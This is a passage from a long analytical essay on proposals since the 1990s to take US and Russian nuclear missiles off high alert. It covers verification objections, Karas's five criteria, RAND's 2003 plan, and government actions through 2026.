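Bailey and Barish judged most of the measures unverifiable, or verifiable only with low confidence. Inspectors could follow every warhead from its missile to a depot and count it there, but they could not prove that Russia had no duplicates elsewhere. Nobody in the West knew the size of the Russian stockpile. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, head of the atomic energy ministry, said that it had peaked at 45,000 warheads, about 12,000 more than generally believed.

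Karas agreed that nobody could rule out hidden spare warheads and concluded that inspectors should watch the missiles instead, because a warhead is of no use in a missile attack until a crew mounts it. Inspectors would need many visits to catch a program that reloaded one or more missiles a day, but roughly the number that START I already allowed might be enough to check long-term compliance from year to year.

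Bailey and Barish thought verification "virtually impossible" for missiles with a disabled part, even under constant surveillance. Karas was more hopeful, provided that crews could not restore the part without opening the silo door, which his remote monitors would watch. However, crews reach the Minuteman safety switch through a separate entrance hatch, so that hatch would need a sensor too.

Garwin also wanted sensors on ordinary American silo lids to send the "undisturbed" signal he had designed for his earth-covered silos. This was meant to give Russia about 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, whatever the state of its own radars. The sensors would not delay a launch, but they address the danger of a false alarm directly, and Garwin thought them easier to achieve than reliable de-alerting. In January 1995 the radar crews suspected a submarine missile, so closed silos in Montana would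 have been only indirect evidence that no attack was under way. That evidence would still have been useful if, as Forden told Karas, Russians did not expect a submarine strike without ICBMs.

For submarines, which are harder to monitor, Garwin proposed locating one boat at a time, on request, by radio:

1. Russia sends a coded request naming one submarine, and the United States passes it on.
2. Within 30 minutes the boat rises to a depth at which it can communicate with satellites.
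3. At an exact, agreed moment a satellite sends it a coded signal. A sealed device on board immediately recodes the signal and sends it back to that satellite and to others. The boat also broadcasts its position from satellite navigation.
4. A Russian computer compares the times at which the reply reached the different satellites, works out the boat's position and checks it against the broadcast one.

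Radio signals travel 0.3 kilometers in a microsecond, so a boat one kilometer from its stated position would change the travel time by up to about three microseconds. Satellites can time signals much more precisely than that, and the patrol areas would be hundreds or thousands of kilometers across. Garwin would have attached the device to the hull with wires or optical fibers that reveal tampering, to stop anyone from moving it to another vessel. Karas, considering a radio buoy for the same job, could not see how to rule out moving the buoy to another vessel.

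Garwin acknowledged that the method would have briefly exposed each submarine, and he invited others to work on the problem. It also would have verified only where a submarine was, not how soon it could fire, and Bailey and Barish were right on that point.

They also warned that in a crisis a government might regard foreign inspectors as "enemy agents" and restrict their access. Automatic sensors reduce that problem because nobody has to be on the base, but a government can still switch them off. Garwin accepted that if cooperation stopped, countries would have to go back to launch on warning or hide more of their weapons. The verification objection is therefore strong against the submarine measures but much weaker against the silo measures, because restoring hundreds of missiles in silos would require visible work at hundreds of known places.

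### Cost, safety and theft

The analyst Vladimir Belous made the most detailed Russian complaint about cost. He wrote in a Moscow military weekly in September 1997, two months before the *Scientific American* article, so he was answering earlier proposals to remove warheads. As Karas quotes him, Belous counted about 3,600 warheads in 19 missile divisions. He argued that each division would need a guarded, climate-controlled store for 180 to 200 warheads, and that each store would cost several million dollars. Every missile would also need an electronic simulator in place of its warhead so that crews could keep checking the missile's condition. Moving the warheads to central depots hundreds or thousands of kilometers away would be costly and risky, he wrote.

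Karas was not persuaded, because most of these warheads were on missiles that Russia would have to give up under START II anyway, and removing the warheads cost less than destroying the missiles early. He saw no need to store warheads at every base, because reinstalling them would take much longer than transporting them. He also saw no need for a simulator on a missile awaiting destruction, since leaving it off would be further proof that nobody meant to use the missile again.

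Belous argued more convincingly that a submarine in port without its warheads would be useless and defenseless, and that an enemy could destroy it with one or two nuclear weapons, or even with conventional ones. Karas agreed that this measure would burden Russia far more than the United States, which kept most of its submarines at sea.

The United States also had a cost problem, since by Blair's estimate the Air Force would have needed years to reload the whole Minuteman force. Buying more equipment and training more crews would have given it the means to win a re-alerting race, while buying nothing would in practice have meant giving up the missiles. Bailey and Barish saw the same dilemma in training, because crews could not restore the weapons in time without regular exercises, and Congress might well cut the money for those exercises in peacetime. This is a serious objection to removing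 warheads from missiles that a country still wants to use, but it has little force against the safety switch, which two workers can reset in a single visit.

The safety objections also apply to some measures more than others. Bailey and Barish warned that engineers might have to recertify or redesign weapons whose parts were stored separately. They also warned that missiles might fail when crews restored their power, as light bulbs tend to fail when switched on. This second warning may apply to a missile without its battery, but hardly to the Minuteman switch, which maintenance crews already used routinely.

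Bailey and Barish objected that a warhead is easier to steal or sabotage when it is off its missile, especially on the road. However, their paper also relies on General Habiger, who had visited Russian storage sites in June 1998 and called the security of Russia's weapons "excellent." If he was right, storage was a smaller risk than they suggested. Blair argued that storage would make theft harder. Forces on alert keep warheads moving between bases, depots and repair shops, particularly in Russia, and he thought a locked depot with an exact inventory would be safer.

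A depot that protects warheads from theft may still be an easy target for missiles. In his 2008 essay, Blair conceded that even a few hidden weapons could threaten an arsenal stored in a handful of places. Before any country moved its warheads to central storage, he wanted an inventory that accounted for every warhead, participation by all five recognized nuclear powers, agreed rules for re-alerting, possible limits on conventional forces, and depots that could withstand a small nuclear attack. By setting such demanding conditions, Blair nearly accepted the objection, at least for central storage.

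### Disarmament under another name

Bailey and Barish suspected that advocates wanted de-alerting because treaties were too slow for them. The label "early deactivation" fits much of the 1997 list. More importantly, Bailey and Barish argued that if Washington retired its own weapons early, Russia would get the American reductions without having to ratify START II. That treaty would require Russia to give up its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, a concession the United States had sought for years. They also expected early retirement to be hard to undo, because factories no longer made many of the parts, trained crews would leave and nobody would fund the upkeep of missiles awaiting destruction.

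Blair openly hoped for eventual abolition, but he also told the senators that a president could put weapons back on alert in small or large numbers if an emergency required it. Karas noticed a tension between this statement and the 1997 article, which had implied that the weapons left on alert would suffice and that the United States would never need to re-alert the rest.

The charge accurately describes Blair's eventual goal, but it does not show that the first steps were unsafe. The worry about bargaining is more substantial, though it assumes that Russia would otherwise carry out START II in exchange for the American cuts.

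### Karas's five criteria

Karas took the danger of high alert seriously and still found most of the remedies wanting. He judged each measure by five criteria:

- **Visibility:** the other country can see that the weapons are off alert.
- **Expense:** the cost and technical difficulty do not put either country off.
- **Survivability balance:** the measure does not leave either country's forces, taken as a whole, dangerously exposed to attack.
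- **Timing equivalence:** both countries need about the same time to re-alert.
- **Relationship to START:** the measure helps the treaties along, or at least does not delay them.

He added that no measure should make it easier to steal warheads. His main findings were these:

| Measure | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from land-based missiles | Inspectors can check a sample; restoring a large force takes weeks or months | Central depots are vulnerable; American submarine missiles could still destroy Russian silos |
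| Disable power or guidance | Cheaper; warheads stay in their silos; quick reversal leaves little room for a head start | Inspectors might miss a backup; leaders gain only hours or days |
| Immobilize silo lids | Simple technology | Crews must undo it for maintenance, probably more often on Russia's aging missiles |
| Disable truck launchers | Cheap to carry out | Needs frequent inspections; the United States has no mobile missiles to disable in return |
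| Keep submarines at sea on modified alert | Almost free | Russia cannot see it and so is unlikely to respond |
| Keep submarines out of range | Reduces the threat to Russian silos without endangering American boats | Costly to verify; Russia cannot do the same |

The second row shows how the criteria conflict. A longer delay gives leaders more time to recognize a false alarm, but it also gives whoever re-alerts first more time to strike.

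Karas concluded that it was hard to find any measure that convincingly met all five criteria. Several looked promising for weapons already due for elimination, because a country has little need to protect or quickly restore a missile it is about to scrap. He therefore preferred to deactivate those weapons first, which would also remove part of the reason for keeping the rest on alert. In the meantime, he preferred that the two countries share early-warning data.

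Karas acknowledged that his verdict was conditional. Someone who believes, like Blair, that a few hundred safe warheads deter everyone can give little weight to survivability and timing, and so find several measures acceptable. Karas also did not score the existing alert posture by the same criteria, although it exposes Russia's garaged missiles to attack and forces Russian leaders to decide within minutes.

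All these assessments are analyses on paper, and Garwin called his own a "first rough draft." None reports a trial in which crews took missiles off alert, inspectors checked them, and the crews were then timed as they restored them.

### RAND's phased plan of 2003

Karas's preferred course depended on START II, which never took effect. In May 2003 David Mosher and Lowell Schwartz of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, presented a new study at a seminar in Washington. By then Russia had withdrawn its ratification and could keep its SS-18 and SS-24 missiles for longer, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the meeting, *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003). The United States and Russia had instead signed the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited the number of deployed warheads. In slides for a National Academy of Sciences committee, also titled *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow*,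 Mosher objected that the treaty did not cover how the forces operated, which he thought mattered more than their size.

The RAND analysts estimated that only 20 to 200 Russian warheads might survive an American attack, a lower range than the 137 to 418 that Blair and colleagues had expected Russia to keep out of reach. The lower estimate makes Russia's position in a re-alerting race look even worse. Russia's one satellite assigned to North America could observe the American missile fields only a quarter of the time.

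Mosher and Schwartz compared ten options, including several from the 1997 proposal, such as removing the W88 warheads and moving submarines away from Russia. Mosher particularly favored sensors around the silos. They would record heat, noise, motion or video and send the data by both land line and satellite to a monitoring center in the other country. This is close to Garwin's idea, with several kinds of sensor so that one failure would not disable the system. Mosher wanted thorough testing first, because a faulty sensor could itself cause a false alarm.

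Their plan was more gradual than the 1997 proposal. Within a year, the United States would unilaterally stand down the forces it was giving up under the Moscow Treaty, pull its submarines back, lower the readiness of 150 silo missiles, about a third of the total, and commit to installing the sensors. It would then remove the W88s over several years. A fully cooperative relationship, with negotiated verification of lower alert levels, might take ten to fifteen years. Keeping most of its silo missiles ready would have reduced the risk to the United States in a re-alerting race, but it would also have reassured Russia less.

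Rose Gottemoeller of the Carnegie Endowment, who chaired the seminar, doubted that the Navy would welcome moving its submarines. Mosher agreed that the Navy would not move them voluntarily and said only a president could make it happen.

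## What governments did, from 1998 to 2026

General Habiger, whose command would have had to carry out the American steps, gave the first official answer. In early 1998 he invited Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel to Strategic Command, spent about eight hours with them, and told them that the United States and Russia were already on a stable and verifiable "glide path" to lower alert. In the interview excerpted by the Northeast Asia Peace and Security Network, he said Russia's almost 3,000 ready weapons would fall to about 1,000 under START II and probably to fewer than 700 under START III. "What problem are we working here?" he asked. He objected only to unilateral steps, which he thought would tempt the other side to look for vulnerabilities and wonder whether it could "pull something off."

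Habiger's forecast depended on START II, which Russia had not ratified, and on START III, which the two governments had not begun to negotiate. It also did not address decision time, since a Russian president with 700 ready weapons would have had no more time to judge whether an alarm was false than one with 3,000.

On 31 March 1998, the day of Habiger's interview, Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee that an interagency group was examining steps the two countries might take together or in parallel, but that the administration had not decided on any (*US Deterrence Posture and Requirements*, Warner, 1998). Warner also described a directive on nuclear weapons that President Clinton had signed in November 1997, the month the *Scientific American* article appeared. It was the first revision of such guidance in more than 15 years. Clinton dropped the old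 language about winning a protracted nuclear war and repeated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning. But he kept the capability to respond promptly to any attack, to complicate an enemy's calculations. The 1997 proposal would have removed that capability from every American silo missile, so Clinton could not have adopted it without reversing guidance he had just signed.

A year later the Pentagon rejected the idea. In his *Statement of the Honorable Edward L. Warner, III* (1999), Warner told the same subcommittee that many de-alerting measures were unverifiable and that the verifiable ones could set off a dangerous race to re-alert in a crisis. His one example of a verifiable measure was removing warheads. He did not mention the Minuteman safety switches, which can be reset far faster than warheads can be put back.

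Outsiders cannot check how officials reached this view. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) report that the armed services and Strategic Command reviewed about 100 de-alerting ideas in the early 1990s and apparently carried out some of them, but the details are still secret.

### The Russian position

Blair and colleagues had expected Moscow to follow an American lead. The United States never took the lead they had in mind, so nobody knows whether Russia would have followed, but the evidence suggested that it was unlikely to. In April 1998 a Pentagon agency concluded that the Russian government was not especially worried about its warning systems and had no interest in de-alerting. By 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie still knew of no case of Russia expressing interest. Russian officials complained much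 more about American missile defenses.

In 2009 the commander of Russia's missile forces, General Nikolai Solovtsov, said that at least 96 percent of his missile systems could be ready within "several dozen seconds." Kristensen and McKinzie doubted this. After talking to retired Russian officers, they estimated that 90 to 95 percent of the SS-18s in silos were on alert, but only about 15 percent of the truck-mounted SS-25s. In 2012 the missile forces nearly doubled the time their truck launchers spent in the field, to as much as 18 days at a stretch, which made the trucks harder to destroy but did not slow a launch.

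### What the two governments agreed instead

In September 1997 the US and Russian foreign ministers confirmed in letters the promise made at Helsinki that, by the end of 2003, their countries would deactivate the missiles START II was to eliminate. The promise depended on the treaty taking effect. Russia ratified START II in 2000 with conditions, but the US Senate never approved the protocol that extended the treaty's deadlines. Russia abandoned START II after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so the 2003 deadline never became binding.

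The Clinton administration preferred to address false alarms by sharing warning data with Russia. At a Moscow summit in September 1998, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange information about missile and space launches continuously, set up a joint warning center in Moscow, and create a system for announcing launches in advance. Warner presented this plan to the senators as the direct way to address the danger that others wanted to reduce by de-alerting.

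A temporary version of the center did work. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched the warning data together at an Air Force base in Colorado. The arrangement ended within weeks. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed an agreement to set up the permanent center in Moscow. The United States had turned down de-alerting partly because it thought the center was a better idea, but the center never opened. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, trace its failure through the Clinton and Bush years and add that the Obama administration tried to revive it under another name, with little success.

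Britain went further than the United States or Russia. In July 1998 the British government announced that it would keep a single submarine on patrol, with 48 warheads, and that its missiles would normally need days of notice to fire instead of a few minutes. Blair and his colleagues had proposed a similar modified alert for American submarines. The government refused to end continuous patrols or store the warheads ashore, arguing that sending a submarine to sea in a crisis could make the crisis worse. Britain adopted the longer notice even though no foreign inspector can confirm it.

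### Campaign promises and posture reviews

Two American presidents promised before taking office to address the alert status of nuclear weapons. In May 2000, George W. Bush said as a candidate that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status." In its nuclear posture review, finished around the start of 2002, his administration denied that American weapons were on a hair trigger.

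Bush's officials moved many warheads from missiles into a reserve that crews could remount over weeks, months or years. When a reporter asked whether this was de-alerting, J. D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the word usually meant taking weapons due for retirement off alert. That definition excludes the bombers that stood down in 1991 but stayed in service. The reserve was meant to let a president add warheads "in proportion to the severity of an evolving crisis." Kristensen and McKinzie point out that this purpose is hard to reconcile with the official warning against re-alerting in a crisis.

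Barack Obama promised in October 2007 to work with Russia to take ballistic missiles off hair-trigger alert. The promise appeared on the White House website in early 2009 and disappeared within months. In the Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010, his administration kept nearly all ICBMs on alert, again citing the danger of a race to put missiles back on alert. In June 2013, Obama issued new guidance directing the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans, while keeping the ability to do it.

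Brown and Lewis thought a president should go further in the same direction and change the military's orders before changing its hardware. They proposed telling the military to plan and practice for retaliation over days. Some forces would stay on alert, but no plan would depend on a decision within minutes. This would avoid the re-alerting race, because no disabled missiles would have to be made ready again. But Russia would have nothing to inspect, and a president could drop the policy during the kind of alarm it was meant for.

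Some of the strongest support for de-alerting came from retired commanders. Habiger said after leaving the service that the choice to de-alert was political and that neither technical difficulties nor the risks of re-alerting ruled it out. General James Cartwright, another former head of Strategic Command, led a commission for Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair had helped found. The commission's 2012 report described a schedule for responding to a warning of attack, much like the one Blair had set out in the 1990s. Warning crews may get three minutes to report whether an attack is real, a commander may get 30 seconds to brief the president on the options, and the president has at most 12 minutes to decide.

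Keith Payne, who had opposed de-alerting in 1998, countered this argument at a congressional hearing in 2012. He said that an ICBM gives the president the most time to think because it can launch so quickly once the decision is made. That is true in most crises, but not in the case that worried Blair, when warheads seem to be on their way to the silos and waiting means losing the missiles.

Other governments pressed the issue at the United Nations, where in 2007 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution calling for lower operational readiness of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, but the Assembly has passed similar resolutions by large majorities since. New Zealand and Switzerland, two of the sponsors, paid for Kristensen and McKinzie's study, which tested the official objection numerically. The study assumed that the United States and Russia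 had taken every strategic weapon off alert and that one then attacked the other by surprise, with two warheads aimed at each silo. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that 88 American or 37 Russian silo-based warheads would survive. Using a Pentagon computer model, they calculated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each, fired at American cities, could cause more than 115 million casualties.

Whether that is enough to deter an attack is the same question that divided Blair and Payne. For the American side, the Pentagon had largely answered it in a May 2012 report to Congress, where it judged that even a large Russian build-up would have "little to no effect" on the American ability to retaliate, mainly because of the submarines at sea. Blair had given the same reason for thinking that the silo missiles did not need to be on alert.

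In 2015 a second Global Zero commission, also under Cartwright, proposed that the United States and Russia take their missiles off alert in stages over ten years. Russia had annexed Crimea the year before, and neither government took up the plan.

### The 1997 list against the record

Kristensen and McKinzie cover most of the record on American forces up to 2012. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* gives submarine figures for around 2021, and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists the nuclear forces Russia still has.

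| Proposed in 1997 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store the warheads of 50 MX missiles | The MX stayed on alert until the Air Force retired it, between 2003 and 2005 | Met late, by retirement |
| Pin open the Minuteman III safety switches | In 2012, 98 percent of the 450 missiles were on high alert | Never met |
| Store the warheads of eight US submarines | The Navy took four out of the nuclear force and kept 14 | Half met |
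| Cut other Trident missiles from eight warheads to four | Average of four to five in 2012 and about four around 2021 | Roughly met, under treaty limits |
| Replace the W88 warheads | The W88 is still in service, and the government began refurbishing it in 2021 | Never met |
| Keep US submarines at sea 24 hours from readiness, most of them out of range | In 2012, four or five were within range and could fire within 15 minutes of an order | Never met |
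| Store the warheads of 46 Russian SS-24s | Russia retired the missiles in the 2000s | Met late, by retirement |
| Immobilize Russia's other silo missiles due to retire | Russia scrapped many, but 40 SS-18s with ten warheads each remain | Partly met, by retirement |
| Disable Russia's truck launchers | Russia has 198 newer ones, and disabled none | Never met |
| Store the warheads of 15 Russian submarines and keep the rest 24 hours from readiness | The fleet shrank from 26 boats to 13, and the missiles on board are ready within minutes | Partly met, by retirement |

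Governments took most of the proposed steps that reduced the number of weapons, though years late and for other reasons. They took none of the steps that would have lengthened the time needed to launch a weapon still in service.

Some of the reductions had more to do with saving money than with worry about false alarms. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to keep its forces at START I levels until Russia ratified START II, which limited its freedom to remove and store the warheads of the MX or of eight submarines. By 1999, keeping the last four submarines in the nuclear force would have cost an extra five to six billion dollars over six years, and Warner asked Congress to allow their removal from it. The Pentagon kept the MX for the time being as a political and military counterweight to Russia's large silo missiles. When the MX was eventually retired, each missile stayed on alert until its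 turn to be withdrawn, the opposite of what Blair and colleagues had asked for.

Russia's submarines came closest to the 1997 goal, but only because the navy was short of money. It sent no missile submarines on patrol in 2002. This removed the survivable warheads that were supposed to make de-alerting safe, and Russia still had the same reason to launch early.

The Air Force cut the Minuteman III from three warheads to one, a step that START II required but the 1997 proposal did not include. It started with a single wing in 1999 to meet the START I limits, cut nearly all the rest between 2005 and 2009, and finished after the 2010 review. This did more for stability than any other reduction, because an attacker would now have to use about two warheads to destroy one. The Air Force kept the ability to put the extra warheads back.

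### Alert forces in 2026

The number of warheads on alert fell for about 15 years, as Habiger had predicted, and then leveled off. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie counted roughly 920 American and 890 Russian warheads on alert, fewer than Habiger had predicted for START II. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the world total in January 2026 at 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all American or Russian. The comparable total in 2012 was about 1,940, although some of the difference may come from better information.

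They do not divide the total by country, but the American share can be estimated at 720 to 800 warheads. Four hundred Minuteman missiles carry one warhead each, and four or five submarines on full alert each carry 20 missiles with about four warheads apiece. Britain and France account for perhaps 120 more, which would leave Russia with over 1,000. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia's silo and submarine missiles remain ready to launch within minutes.

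American policy on ICBMs has barely changed. About 400 Minutemen are on high alert and can be launched within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. In its 2022 posture review, the Biden administration again said that the United States did not rely on launching under attack, but it again kept the ability to do so. Congress has repeatedly barred the Pentagon, in annual defense acts, from spending money to lower the ICBMs' alert level. The replacement missile is years late, so the Air Force now expects to keep the Minuteman III until at least 2050.

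Russia has made its reliance on warning more explicit. Under the deterrence policy that Putin approved in 2024, Russia could use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data on an incoming ballistic missile attack, or on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. The policy permits a launch in these cases but does not require one, and Kristensen and colleagues found it unclear whether the military had changed its actual plans. Still, Russian officers now have to judge ambiguous signals from drones and cruise missiles as well as from rockets like the one in 1995.

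New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for another year, but after the treaty expired the American government rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal." Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. Talks on a replacement had not begun as that period ended. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday," as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

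Without a treaty, the United States and Russia could reverse the reductions of the past 25 years. On 3 March 2026 the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III with two warheads, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). Russia could in theory increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent, though Kristensen and colleagues expect that reloading the submarines would take months and the ICBMs several years. Russia has so far indicated that it will stay within the old limits.

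China is moving toward the posture that Blair and his colleagues wanted the United States and Russia to give up. In 2012 it kept all its warheads apart from their missiles. It now has about 620 warheads, and Kristensen and Korda think that as many as 34 may be deployed with operational forces. The Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China is also building an early-warning system. American officials expect it to use the missiles and the warning system together for what they call "early warning counterstrike", meaning launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda are more cautious and see an effort to make sure that China could retaliate. Both readings may be right, because missiles in fixed silos give China the same reason to launch early that American and Soviet planners had, which is that an attack could destroy the missiles first.

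On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Their joint statement set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that he would find it hard to make deep American cuts.
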